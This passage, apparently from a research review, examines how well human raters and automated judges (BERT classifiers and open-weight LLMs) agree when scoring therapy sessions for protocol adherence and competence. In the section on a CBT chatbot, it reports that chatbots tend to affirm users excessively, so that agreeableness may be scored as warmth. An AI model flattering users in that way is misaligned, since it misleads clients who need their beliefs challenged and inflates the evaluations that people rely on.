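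The absolute-agreement ICC for all six raters was 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.62. Leaving out one rater who agreed poorly with all the others raised it only to 0.52. The average correlation between pairs of raters, which ignores differences in leniency, was 0.44, almost the same as the six-rater ICC, so the raters disagreed mainly about which sessions were better.

All 14 therapists were trainees on one course, which may have narrowed the range of skill and lowered the ICC. But the raters' written explanations show that they also disagreed about how to apply the scale:

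- When a therapist used a skill well at one point and badly at another, some raters averaged the two, and others scored the best or the worst example.
- When a therapist carried out a technique properly but on a side issue, some raters gave a high score for the technique and others a low score for the choice of issue.
- Sometimes one rater noticed an important theme that the therapist had missed, and marked the therapist down for it, while the other raters had missed it too.

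The raters who didn't notice the theme made an error. The other two disagreements are harder to classify. Suppose a counselor expertly examines a client's thoughts about her job, when the thoughts that keep her drinking are about her marriage. The counselor has done one thing well and another badly, but the scale allows only one score for both. Roth and colleagues call the resulting differences in scores legitimate. If they are right, a session may have no single true score on some items, and the average of six experts' scores is a compromise between reasonable readings of the rubric.

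More detailed wording can settle some of these cases in advance, but raters still agreed poorly on the two new scales that Roth and colleagues tested alongside the CTS-R. Both scales describe specific therapist behaviors for each item. The ICC was 0.39 for the scale of CBT skills and 0.27 for the scale of general therapy skills. The raters had far less practice with the new scales, so comparing them directly with the CTS-R would be unfair. The results do suggest that experienced therapists need more than a well-described scale to agree.

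Raters probably agree more easily when a protocol is very specific. *Outcomes of an adapted prolonged exposure psychotherapy* reports a trial of prolonged exposure, a treatment in which people gradually confront traumatic memories. Raters' kappas ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 across the treatment's modules. Those raters agreed far better than Roth and colleagues' did, although the trial was small and kappas and ICCs aren't directly comparable.

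### Training and clinical experience

Raters' clinical experience may matter less than their training with the instrument, at least for simple material. In Germany, two licensed therapists and four psychology students scored the same 359 videos, in which trainees practiced two CBT tasks with actors playing depressed patients. On a German version of the CTRS, the ICC for the mean of two raters was 0.72 for the therapists, 0.78 for two students who had a five-hour workshop and supervised follow-up meetings, and 0.66 for two students who had a workshop half as long and no supervision. These estimates are too imprecise to rank the three pairs.

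The pairs differed more clearly in their average scores. The therapists and the supervised students both averaged about 2.7 out of 6, while the unsupervised students averaged 3.4. The two unsupervised students agreed fairly well with each other, but their higher average would add about eight points to the total over the CTRS's usual 11 items.

Kühne and colleagues tested whether agreement depended on the number of raters, their independence, their training, the rating scale, the type of therapy or several other features of the studies. None had a statistically significant effect, though training (p = 0.09) and the choice of scale (p = 0.06) came closest. With only 20 studies, the analysis could easily have missed real effects. Descriptions of methods are also too vague for a fine comparison. For example, "independent" raters might have watched separately and never spoken, or might have met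 regularly to discuss their scores.

### Why one session says little about a therapist

Even when raters agree about a session, it may not be typical of the therapist's work. The client may have arrived in crisis, making it inappropriate to set an agenda, or the therapist may have prepared unusually well for the session because it was being recorded. Researchers can use generalizability theory to split the variance in scores among sources such as the therapist, the client, the session and the rater. They can then calculate how reliable an average score would be with any number of sessions and raters.

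In a simple case, several raters score several sessions from each patient's treatment, and the researcher wants to know how treatments rank. The generalizability coefficient is then:

coefficient = P / (P + S/s + R/r + E/(s × r))

P is the variance from lasting differences between patients' treatments, S is the variance from changes between sessions within a treatment, R is the variance from raters reacting differently to particular patients, and E is the remaining variance. The number of sessions per patient is s, and the number of raters per session is r. A rater's general leniency does not appear because it affects every patient equally, but it would have to be added if the scores were compared with a pass mark.

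Wasserman and colleagues applied a version of this formula that also includes the scale's items to a year-long treatment for borderline personality disorder. Their data came from 15 patients, nearly all with six sessions each. Two of four trained coders rated each session. One scale measured how much the therapist interpreted the patient's feelings toward the therapist, the central technique of this treatment. Another measured how well the therapist kept to the treatment's agreed rules, known as its frame.

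These coders' agreement was excellent by the usual standard. The ICC for their combined ratings was 0.93 on ten practice recordings, and differences in their leniency accounted for less than 1% of the variance in the study. But the coefficients for a single session scored by a single coder were only 0.19 and 0.35.

| Sessions per patient | Coders per session | Interpreting feelings toward the therapist | Keeping the treatment frame |
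|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Having one coder rate six sessions helps far more than having six coders rate one session, although both require six ratings per patient. For the treatment frame, with the scale's six items averaged, the variances are about 0.43 for P, 0.50 for S, and 0.30 for all other error together. One session with one coder therefore gives 0.43/1.23, or 0.35. Eliminating the coders' errors would raise this only to about 0.44, because the changes from session to session would remain.

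The same limit applies to an automated judge. Even a perfectly accurate judge would measure a treatment poorly if it scored only one session. Software can score twelve sessions with little more effort than one, while few teams of human raters can manage that many. However, scoring more sessions would not remove an error that the judge repeats every time.

Whether differences between sessions count as error depends on the purpose of the rating. A therapist should interpret the patient's feelings more in some sessions than in others, and a supervisor discussing a particular session needs to know about that session. The differences are a problem when someone uses a few sessions to judge a whole treatment or certify a therapist.

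### How many sessions a stable score needs

Wasserman and colleagues treat a coefficient of 0.7 as the minimum. To reach it, their interpretation scale needed 12 sessions per patient, each rated by two coders, and their treatment-frame scale needed about six sessions, each rated by one coder. These numbers apply to the treatment of a particular patient. Their analysis did not separate therapists from patients, so it does not establish how many sessions would be enough to judge a therapist.

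Goldberg and colleagues' data cover 1,264 sessions from 413 therapists, with one rater for each session. Differences between therapists accounted for only 12% of the variance in total CTRS scores. For individual items, the share ranged from 4% for setting an agenda to 21% for interpersonal effectiveness. The other 88% of the variance in total scores combines differences between clients, sessions, raters and stages of training, which the data can't separate.

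If one session has a reliability of 0.12, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.29 for the mean of three sessions, about the number each therapist had. Reaching 0.7 would take about 17 sessions. Therapists who have finished training would probably need fewer, because many of the therapists in this sample improved between recordings, and the calculation treats that improvement as noise.

A large American trial of treatments for cocaine dependence required fewer ratings, but still many. A stable score for one patient's treatment took about five to ten sessions, and a stable score for a therapist took four to 14 patients, depending on the treatment. Kühne and colleagues also cite this analysis, but give the requirement for cognitive therapy as three patients per therapist and four sessions per patient. Most studies fall well short of either requirement, since the most common practice among those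 Kühne and colleagues reviewed was to rate one session per patient.

Trials often fail to check fidelity adequately in other ways. The 2007 review *Treatment integrity in psychotherapy research* judged that trials in leading journals had adequately addressed treatment integrity for only 3.5% of the treatments they tested. The low count in the 2026 meta-analysis of brain stimulation combined with psychotherapy suggests that the problem persists, although the meta-analysis covers a narrow field and its count includes any monitoring at all. Kühne and colleagues observe that fidelity ratings are often a by-product of trials with a different main purpose. Of the 32 publications they reviewed, nine did not specify whether the raters were trained, and five used untrained raters.

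### Therapists, supervisors and outside observers

Many clinics have no independent raters, so therapists or their supervisors do the rating. In most comparisons, therapists score themselves higher than independent judges do, though in at least one they scored themselves lower. Supervisors' ratings agree only weakly with those of independent judges. In a trial of motivational enhancement therapy, a short treatment based on MI, therapists and supervisors both gave more favorable scores than outside observers did.

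Supervisors may be lenient because they like the therapist or because a low score reflects badly on their teaching. But they also know things an outsider doesn't, such as what happened in earlier sessions and why the therapist dropped the planned agenda. Some of that knowledge is relevant, because competence depends partly on responding to the particular client. Kühne and colleagues suggest choosing supervisors when broad knowledge of the therapist matters most and independent judges when objectivity matters most.

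Testing an automated judge against supervisors' scores is therefore different from testing it against independent raters' scores. A judge trained on supervisors' scores may learn to score as generously as they do. If it reads only the transcript, it may also lack access to some of the reasons for their scores.

### What "as good as a human rater" can mean

Whether a judge is as good as a human rater depends on which raters it is compared with. A perfect judge would have an expected correlation of only about 0.65 with one of Roth and colleagues' six tutors, whose reliability was 0.42, but about 0.92 with one of the Philadelphia raters, if their reliability was 0.84. A correlation of 0.60 would therefore be close to the maximum expected with the tutors but far below it with the Philadelphia raters.

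A low human ICC is therefore easier for an automated judge to match, but matching it is weaker evidence that the judge is reliable. If a judge agrees with the tutors as well as they agree with one another, it has reached a standard that Roth and colleagues consider too low for deciding whether a trainee is competent, at least without safeguards such as a second, blind marker. Matching the Philadelphia raters is a much higher standard, though it partly reflects one team's conventions for applying the CTRS.

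An LLM judge that has only the published rubric is much like the outside expert in the depression trial. It may apply the rubric sensibly and still disagree with an in-house team, and the disagreement alone can't show which is wrong. A classifier trained on the team's own ratings should agree better with that team, but it may agree less well with experts elsewhere.

The fairest test would have the automated judge and a group of human raters, including some from outside the developer's team, score the same sessions independently. It would then compare the judge's agreement with each rater to the raters' agreement with one another. If the judge will be used to certify therapists, the test should also cover several sessions and clients per therapist, because the judge and an expert may agree about one session and both be wrong about the therapist.

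## Is following a protocol the same as delivering it well?

A counselor can carry out every step of a protocol and still serve the client badly. Waltz and colleagues therefore treat competence separately from adherence and tie it to context. *Therapeutic adherence and competence scales for Developmentally Adapted Cognitive Processing Therapy* (Gutermann, Schreiber et al., 2015) summarizes their view that a competent therapist does what the manual prescribes and also takes account of the client's age, the severity of the symptoms and the stage of the therapy. A rater who doesn't know this context can confirm that a counselor reviewed the client's homework, but can't judge how well.

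Suppose the woman who drinks wine in the evenings comes back for her second visit and says that her husband moved out last night. The counselor expresses sympathy, then asks to see her record of when she woke. Reviewing homework is a standard part of a CBT session, so the counselor earns full credit on a checklist. A rater scoring competence would probably mark the counselor down for asking at the wrong moment.

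Experts don't always agree on when it is the wrong moment to follow a protocol. In the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025), 75 mental health professionals and trainees compared the same two written CBT sessions, one by ChatGPT and one by a human therapist. According to Psychiatric News (2025), 7%, or about five people, commented that the human therapist stuck too rigidly to the agenda and missed chances to address the patient's needs.

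Competence in a treatment requires some adherence to it, though adherence doesn't guarantee competence. Nobody can rate how skillfully a counselor examined a client's thoughts if the counselor never examined them. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, call some rating of adherence a precondition for rating competence. *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training* offers a parallel from surgery, where adherence would be choosing the right operation and competence would be performing it well.

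Following the protocol can differ from counseling well when the client's needs change partway through a session. A counselor who put the homework aside to talk about the client's husband would lose a point on the checklist, but most supervisors would approve of the decision. It shows skill as a counselor, though not skill in delivering the planned part of the treatment. Some instruments record such departures. In *Tracking Evidence Based Practice with Youth*, Ward, Regan and colleagues (2013) used a session record with a box for a "crisis of the week" and another for whether the therapist got back to the planned content fully, partly or not at all.

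### How closely the two ratings go together

Gutermann and colleagues developed separate adherence and competence scales for a treatment for adolescents with post-traumatic stress disorder. Two raters scored 30 randomly chosen sessions on both. The total scores had a correlation of 0.65, so the scales shared 42% of their variance. The paper cites similar correlations from two other studies, of 0.69 and of 0.63 to 0.66.

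Random rating error explains little of the gap between 0.65 and 1. The ICC for the two raters' mean score was 0.95 for adherence and 0.94 for competence, so correcting for error raises the correlation only to about 0.69. But 0.65 is probably too high, because the same two people scored both scales from the same recordings. A rater who likes a therapist may score everything that therapist does a little higher, which psychologists call a halo effect. If this liking accounted for 20% of the variance in each total, it would add 0.20 to the correlation, and separate raters for the two scales, each with their own likes and dislikes, would have found 0.45.

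Gutermann and colleagues tried to prevent this by having raters record how much they liked the therapist after ten minutes of video, then try to keep that opinion out of their scores. The researchers doubt that people can follow such an instruction, and add that the raters may have liked some therapists for their competence. Scores on the 21 items of the competence scale also strongly tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this, was 0.96). Gutermann and colleagues suggest that some items may be redundant, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern.

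The scales also overlap in content. Both have items for setting an agenda, reviewing and assigning homework, and using time well, so a therapist who forgot the homework lost points on both.

*Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, on CBT for anxious young people, dealt with the overlap between adherence and competence by removing from the competence score everything that adherence could predict. The remaining score still had a correlation of 0.20 with both the young people's own ratings of their relationship with the therapist and the therapist's formal training in CBT. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that the raters had captured some aspect of skill beyond whether the steps took place.

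### Do clients of higher-scoring therapists improve more?

If a protocol works because of its specific techniques, clients should improve more when therapists use those techniques, and more still when they use them well. The evidence for this is thin. *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled 36 studies and found average correlations with outcome of 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, neither distinguishable from zero.

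Later meta-analyses are somewhat more favorable to competence. Power and colleagues pooled 62 studies of adults. They also summarize a 2014 analysis of seven CBT studies and *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019), which covers therapy for children.

| Meta-analysis | Adherence and outcome (r) | Competence and outcome (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, 36 studies | 0.02 | 0.07 |
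| Seven CBT studies, 2014 | not significant | 0.24 (significant) |
| Collyer and colleagues, children and adolescents | 0.096 (significant) | not significant |
| Power and colleagues, studies that ignore differences between therapists | 0.06 | 0.17 (significant) |
| Power and colleagues, studies that model differences between therapists | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Even the significant correlations are small. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the differences in how clients fared, and one of 0.096 accounts for less than 1%. The 0.096 is the figure for children, and the true correlation may be smaller still, because *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* reports the same number as a *d* (a difference in standard deviations). A *d* of 0.096 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.05.

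The last two rows of the table appear to weaken the case that competence improves outcomes. Some therapists get better results than others for reasons that may have little to do with technique, such as warmth. If those therapists also score higher on competence, a study that ignores who treated whom will attribute the effect of their warmth to their competence. Power and colleagues therefore separately analyzed the studies that model differences between therapists, and the correlation between competence and outcomes fell from 0.17 to 0.03.

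But only seven studies with 517 patients did this, and their 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, which includes 0.17. The adjustment may also remove too much, because some of the difference in skill between therapists is lasting. Measures that combine adherence and competence had a higher correlation, 0.23, in such studies, but that result comes from only three studies and its confidence interval starts at 0.01. Researchers also disagree about what the combined measure should contain.

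The studies behind these averages also differ widely in their results. In the 2014 analysis, the correlation between competence and outcome was 0.38 for depression. Power and colleagues found the strongest links in anxiety treatment and a negative one in addiction treatment, where MI is common. They did not directly test the differences between these groups, so the negative result justifies little more than caution about MI scores.

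### Why a weak link is hard to interpret

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that adherence and competence may matter little for symptoms. But we would also expect low correlations if competence mattered a fair amount and researchers measured it badly in groups of similar therapists.

Trials select, train and supervise their therapists so that all of them deliver the treatment properly. In the study of anxious young people, every therapist's average was above 3, the minimum the researchers considered adequate. If the true correlation between competence and outcome is 0.30 among therapists in general, and a trial's training halves the spread of skill, the correlation within the trial falls to about 0.16. If raters then score one session per patient with a reliability of 0.35, which Wasserman and colleagues found for one of their scales, the expected correlation is 0.16 × √0.35, or about 0.09,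 close to what the meta-analyses found. These studies would therefore have had trouble detecting an effect of skill, though the arithmetic doesn't show that there is one. Power and colleagues expect more variation, and perhaps stronger links, in ordinary clinics.

Clients affect the ratings too. A therapist may try more of the prescribed techniques when a client is getting worse and fewer when a client is recovering. High adherence would then be associated with poor outcomes even if the techniques helped, much as patients who take the most painkillers tend to be those in the most pain. The effect could be large. Owen and Hilsenroth (2014), in *Treatment Adherence*, cite estimates that 12% to 69% of the variance in adherence ratings comes from the client or the particular pairing of client and therapist.

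The bias can also run the other way, because a client who is already feeling better is easier to treat well. When a study had rated several sessions, Power and colleagues preferred the one closest to the end of therapy, when many clients would already have improved. Some of their 0.17 may therefore reflect improvement that made therapists look skillful. Role plays with actors avoid both problems, and *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* notes that researchers have recommended them for this reason. But an actor has no symptoms to improve, so role plays can't show whether skill helps clients.

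A correlation also detects only a steady rise or fall. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study that found no such trend for competence, although the most competent tenth of therapists had better results and the least competent tenth had the worst. Gutermann and colleagues cite another, in which moderate adherence predicted a decline in adolescents' internalizing problems, such as anxiety and low mood. If too little and too much adherence are harmful, the correlation could be zero even though adherence matters a great deal.

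### When therapists depart from the protocol

Owen and Hilsenroth looked for an effect of adherence in how much it varied between sessions with the same client. Most studies instead compare clients' average adherence scores. Two clients can have the same average even if one's therapist used the prescribed techniques evenly throughout and the other's used them heavily in some sessions and lightly in others.

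Owen and Hilsenroth studied 70 clients of 28 trainee therapists in psychodynamic therapy, which explores feelings, relationships and recurring patterns in a person's life. Independent raters scored adherence in the third session, the ninth and one near the end. For each client, Owen and Hilsenroth fitted a straight line through the three scores and measured how far the scores varied from it. This variation correlated at 0.41 with the reduction in symptoms and at 0.32 with the client's own estimate of improvement. After allowing for differences between therapists, it accounted for about 10% of the variance in each outcome. Average adherence correlated at 0.21 and 0.17 with the same outcomes, and neither correlation was significant.

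Owen and Hilsenroth explain this by saying that good therapists adjust how closely they follow the protocol. They propose treating the best level of adherence as a range that depends on the client, and redefining competence as the ability to guide these adjustments with "tact and timing". Other researchers call this continual adjustment "responsiveness".

The finding needs replication before anyone builds a scoring rule on it. Three scores per client are very few for estimating variation, all the therapists were in training, and the study left out clients who quit before the ninth session. The study also doesn't show which came first. Flexible therapists may have helped their clients more, or clients who were improving may have given their therapists more freedom to vary. Still, the finding complicates the advice to average over many sessions, because averaging removes the variation that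 predicted outcome here.

Stronger evidence comes from a trial that Ward and colleagues describe, with 174 children aged 7 to 13. The researchers randomly assigned therapists to use standard manuals, a modular version of the same procedures, or their usual practice. The modular version let therapists change the order and choice of procedures under set rules, and children treated with it improved more than those treated with the standard manuals. (Three of the paper's authors may earn income from a manual based on the modular version.) The rules for adapting were part of the protocol, so a therapist could depart from the usual order and still adhere perfectly. The result therefore doesn't mean that therapists should improvise. Ward and colleagues also point out that a clinic needs some record of what therapists do to tell useful adaptation from drift away from the treatment.

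An automated judge using a checklist that assumes a fixed order would count the modular therapists' adaptations as errors. To prevent this, the developer would have to give the judge the rules for adapting and the facts about the client that those rules depend on. Many of those facts come from earlier sessions.

### What agreement on the CTRS can support

Gutermann and colleagues list the CTRS, which many papers call the Cognitive Therapy Scale, as a measure of competence. Researchers nonetheless use it as evidence that therapists followed CBT. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites two studies that used versions of the scale in therapy for people with intellectual disabilities as evidence that the therapists used recognizable CBT techniques.

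The scale partly reflects adherence, since a skipped task can earn a 0, but the total can hide omissions. A therapist who scores 5 on eight items and 0 on the other three has 40 points, the usual pass mark. So does a therapist who scores 4 on seven items and 3 on four. The first was excellent at most of CBT but may have left three parts out, while the second did everything moderately well. The scale also has no item for techniques that a protocol rules out, although adherence by definition includes avoiding them.

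Confusing adherence with competence matters more when software does the rating. Suppose a developer reports that a judge's scores correlate at 0.65 with experts' competence scores, and calls the result a validated measure of skill. In Gutermann and colleagues' data, the adherence total alone correlated at 0.65 with the competence total. A judge that detected the prescribed steps perfectly, but did not measure how well the therapist carried them out, could therefore reach 0.65.

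A judge might also match experts' CTRS totals closely by tracking general fluency and warmth, yet miss that the therapist never reviewed the homework. Agreement on the CTRS supports the claim that a judge can rank or grade sessions roughly as those experts do, but it takes agreement on a checklist to support the claim that the judge can tell whether certain steps took place. A developer who wants to make both claims needs both tests, including sessions where adherence and quality differ, such as the one where the counselor asks for the homework at the wrong moment.

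*Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training* argues that the distinction matters little in everyday practice if the concern is the overall standard of treatment. That seems right for a clinic that only wants to know whether its care is acceptable. The argument is less convincing for training, because a therapist who skips steps needs to learn them, while one who performs them mechanically needs practice choosing when and how to use them.

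### A chatbot scored on a scale for human therapists

A study by Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, shows how easily following a protocol can be confused with delivering it well. A chatbot delivered one session of CBT to each of 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that each session lasted 30 minutes, and that a second language model tracked the time and the conversation and steered the chatbot from one phase of the session to the next.

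Trained graduate students read the transcripts and scored them on the CTRS, knowing that the therapist was a chatbot. The chatbot reached the pass mark of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies that used the same scale.

How the chatbot compares with humans depends heavily on which therapists it is compared with. Across 17 comparisons, it scored 0.30 standard deviations below the human average. In the six studies of high methodological quality, the difference was 0.08 and not significant, and in five of medium quality the chatbot scored 0.52 higher. Human scores in the remaining six must have been well above the chatbot's. Some of that spread may reflect real differences in skill, but different teams of raters scored each group of therapists. In the German study of role plays, two unsupervised raters were lenient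 enough to add about eight points to a CTRS total, whereas the gap between the chatbot and the human average is 2.2 points. A gap this small can't show whether the chatbot was as competent as a therapist, and Herbener told Dolan that similar scores don't make the two equally competent.

The pattern across items is more informative, although it also depends partly on comparisons with other teams' ratings. The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but worse on CBT-specific skills, including identifying key beliefs, guiding users to their own conclusions and adapting the strategy to the person.

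Herbener told Dolan that such chatbots "show promise in adhering" to the CBT protocol but may have trouble adapting to individuals. The ratings support the point about adapting. Testing adherence requires a different instrument, such as a checklist of the steps a first session should contain, because a session could skip several of them and still total 38 on the CTRS. Any claim about adherence would also be about the whole system, because the second model managed the order of the session.

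The high empathy scores also need careful interpretation. The scale was designed for recordings of human therapists, but the students had only text. Herbener also points out that chatbots tend to affirm users excessively, while therapists often need to challenge a client's beliefs. Using a scale made for people may lead to the chatbot's agreeableness being scored as warmth.

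## How well do automated judges agree with experts on real sessions?

Graduate students scored Herbener and colleagues' chatbot by hand. Researchers have been trying to automate this kind of scoring for more than a decade, and the basic test has stayed the same. They run the software on recordings of real clients and compare its ratings with those of trained people.

### Classifiers trained on human ratings

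Atkins and colleagues trained their MI classifier on nine-tenths of the 148 sessions and had it code the remaining tenth, then repeated this until it had coded every session. They studied the 12 codes that appeared in at least 2% of speaking turns. For each code they calculated the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random turn with the code than to a random turn without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The AUCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.81 and averaged 0.72.

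Three people each coded the same 31 sessions, which provided a human benchmark. The table shows the ICCs for three summary scores that MI trainers use.

| Summary score | Among human coders | Classifier with human coders |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of reflections to questions | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Share of questions that are open | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Share of reflections that are complex | 0.52 | 0.10 |

The classifier was good at telling questions from reflections but often confused simple reflections with complex ones. It ignored the order of turns, so it couldn't compare a reflection with what the client had just said. It also had no access to the audio. When one counselor said "So you are you do have housing now", the coders heard a reflection, but the classifier labeled it a closed question.

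Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions*, studied CBT recordings from the Philadelphia training program. They used 100 of the 1,118 sessions with CTRS scores to adapt their speech recognition software. The other 1,018 came from 383 therapists. The software got about 46% of words wrong, although fillers such as "um" inflate that figure. A neural network built on BERT, an early language model, predicted from the transcripts whether each session's total reached the pass mark of 40. No therapist appeared in both the training and the test sessions.

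The measure was the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, averaged over passes and fails. About 76% of sessions failed, so a model that always predicted "fail" would score 43%. The best network scored 72.6%. By a rough estimate, two human raters would score about 81% against each other, assuming their totals are normally distributed and correlate at 0.84, the ICC for this program's raters.

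However, the best network was also given the clinic, the type of client and the therapist's stage of training. Networks given only the words scored at most 65.5%, less than the 67.7% from a simple program that weighed 32 informative words. The human raters usually knew the clinic and the training stage too, so the network may have learned their expectations, as Flemotomos and colleagues acknowledge. It predicted all 11 CTRS items before adding them up, but the published results cover only the total, so they don't show how well it rated items such as the agenda or homework review.

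Text chats have no tone of voice for a text-based judge to miss. Pellemans, Salmi and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing*, trained a Dutch version of BERT on 253 chats from a suicide prevention helpline. Its kappa with the human codes was 0.69 across 17 kinds of counselor message. The F1 score was 0.85 for closed questions and 0.86 for affirmations, but only 0.39 for advice without permission and 0.31 for confrontation. Motivational interviewing rules out those last two, so the classifier was weakest on some of the messages that matter most for adherence. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers split the data by message, so messages from one chat could appear in both training and testing.

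### Thirty sessions and sixty yes-or-no items

*Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges instead of classifiers. The judges read transcripts of real sessions from a trial of CBT that aimed to improve the social lives of people with schizophrenia and similar conditions. Some other researchers have used simulated sessions for such tests, including Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026) in *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing*.

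The trial produced 318 usable recordings of sessions planned to last an hour. Two expert supervisors rated 30 of them on the Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis, which has ten categories with six items each. Typical items are whether the therapist and client set an agenda, and whether the therapist asked what might get in the way of the homework. Both supervisors rated ten of the 30 sessions, and the kappa for their agreement was 0.71.

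An item gets a 1 if the therapist did what it describes or had good reason to leave it out, and a 0 if the therapist should have done it and didn't. Deciding whether an omission was appropriate can require knowing the client and the stage of treatment.

Pillai and colleagues used three open-weight models as judges: Qwen3.5-9B and two versions of Gemma 4, the larger with 26 billion parameters. They ran the models on local computers to protect patients' privacy. None of the three is a frontier model, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 could rate the same sessions.

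The transcripts also lacked information that any model would need to rate some items properly. One item is about whether the therapist's tone was empathetic, but the judges had no audio. Another is about whether the therapist spoke without frequent hesitations, but the researchers had removed words such as "um" and "uh" while cleaning the text.

### Does it help to find the evidence first?

Pillai and colleagues compared three ways of scoring. In the first, the model scores each item and then explains the score. In the second, it quotes one or two relevant passages, assesses whether they satisfy the item, and then gives a score. This order should make it harder for the model to choose a score first and justify it afterward. The third method adds a critic to the second. Another copy of a model comments on each rating, and the first model revises its answers.

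They also varied how many items the model rated at once, from all 60 in one prompt to a single six-item category in each of ten prompts. The table shows each model's kappa with the experts for the first two ways of scoring.

| Items in each prompt | Qwen, score first | Qwen, evidence first | Larger Gemma, score first | Larger Gemma, evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
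| 24 or 36 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 18 or 24 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

Finding evidence first helped the larger Gemma a great deal, however the items were divided. When it scored first, it was much too lenient, with an estimated rate of 1s 24 to 28 percentage points too high. Finding evidence first reduced this excess to about 15 points, plausibly because the model gave credit by default unless it had to find a passage to justify it.

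The paper claims that evidence-first reasoning improves the ratings, but this holds across all prompt sizes for only one of its three models. Asking for evidence before the score clearly helped Qwen only when it rated six items at a time. With larger sets, it made little difference or gave slightly worse results. Qwen can reason before it writes an answer, so its reasoning may have covered the evidence even when the prompt asked for the score first. For the smaller Gemma, the order changed balanced accuracy by no more than 0.02. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the judge matches the experts' 1s and how often it matches their 0s, and guessing gives 0.5.

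The critic had mixed effects as well. It helped the larger Gemma reach a kappa of 0.50, the highest in the study, with all 60 items in one prompt. But when Qwen rated six items at a time, adding the critic lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.72 to 0.65.

Pillai and colleagues chose a setup that used Qwen with evidence first and six items per prompt, and it had a kappa of 0.46. They preferred it to the setup that reached 0.50 because Qwen is about a third the size of the other model and its scores were, on average, neither too high nor too low.

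### How large is the gap between the judge and the experts?

The judge's kappa of 0.46 is well below the experts' 0.71, and the judge probably falls further short of the best possible score than that gap suggests. If the experts' errors are independent, a perfect judge would correlate at about √0.71, or 0.84, with each expert. (For yes-or-no ratings, kappa and correlation are nearly equal when both raters say yes about equally often.) A better judge could therefore agree with each expert more closely than the experts agree with each other, exceeding what Pillai and colleagues call the human upper bound.

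The reported agreement is also likely to be too high because the researchers chose the judge's setup using the same 30 sessions on which they measured its agreement. They picked the best of 45 combinations of three models, five ways of dividing the items and three ways of scoring. Some combinations will have done well partly by luck, and the best one is more likely than most to be one of them. When the researchers ran the chosen setup three times, its correlation with the experts was 0.41, 0.42 and 0.45, and they report 0.45 as the headline figure. These differences are small, but all three runs used the sessions that had determined the choice, so a fair estimate would need new expert ratings.

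The published confidence interval for that correlation, 0.41 to 0.49, is about as wide as it would be if the 1,800 item ratings were independent. But they came from 30 sessions, and ratings within a session tend to be correlated, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Pooling all 60 items inflates the result as well, so the table shows the chosen setup's results within each category.

| Category | Balanced accuracy | Correlation with experts |
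|---|---|---|
| Social skills training | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Key cognitions | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Agenda | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Homework | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Understanding | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Collaboration | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Choice of interventions | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Guided discovery | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Feedback | 0.54 | 0.08 |

The ten correlations average 0.26, compared with 0.45 for all the items together. The confidence intervals for the bottom six categories include zero. Some of these correlations are low partly because nearly every therapist got the same rating. Pillai and colleagues give this reason for two categories, choice of interventions and interpersonal effectiveness, where balanced accuracy is much better than the correlation suggests. It doesn't account for the poor results on feedback, collaboration and guided discovery, where balanced accuracy is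 also close to guessing.

The result for feedback is surprising because Pillai and colleagues had classed feedback as easy to observe. Its items include whether the therapist asked for reactions to the current session. The experts may also have disagreed more about feedback than about homework, since the human kappa of 0.71 covers all ten categories together. Without human agreement for each category, we can't tell how much of the judge's disagreement with the experts comes from the items themselves.

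### Correcting an average with a few expert ratings

Even a judge that makes many errors can help to estimate how well a whole program follows its protocol. Pillai and colleagues did this for their 288 unrated sessions with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023. The judge scores every session, experts score a sample, and the sample shows how far the judge's average is off:

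corrected rate = judge's rate on unrated sessions + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the rated sessions)

Suppose the judge scores therapists as complying with 70% of items in the sessions experts didn't rate. In the sessions experts did rate, the judge's figure is 60% and the experts' is 68%. The judge's figure was 8 points too low there, so the corrected rate for the unrated sessions is 70 + 8, or 78%.

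The 8-point correction is itself uncertain because it comes from a small sample. When the rated and unrated sessions are separate random samples, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(J²/N + D²/n)

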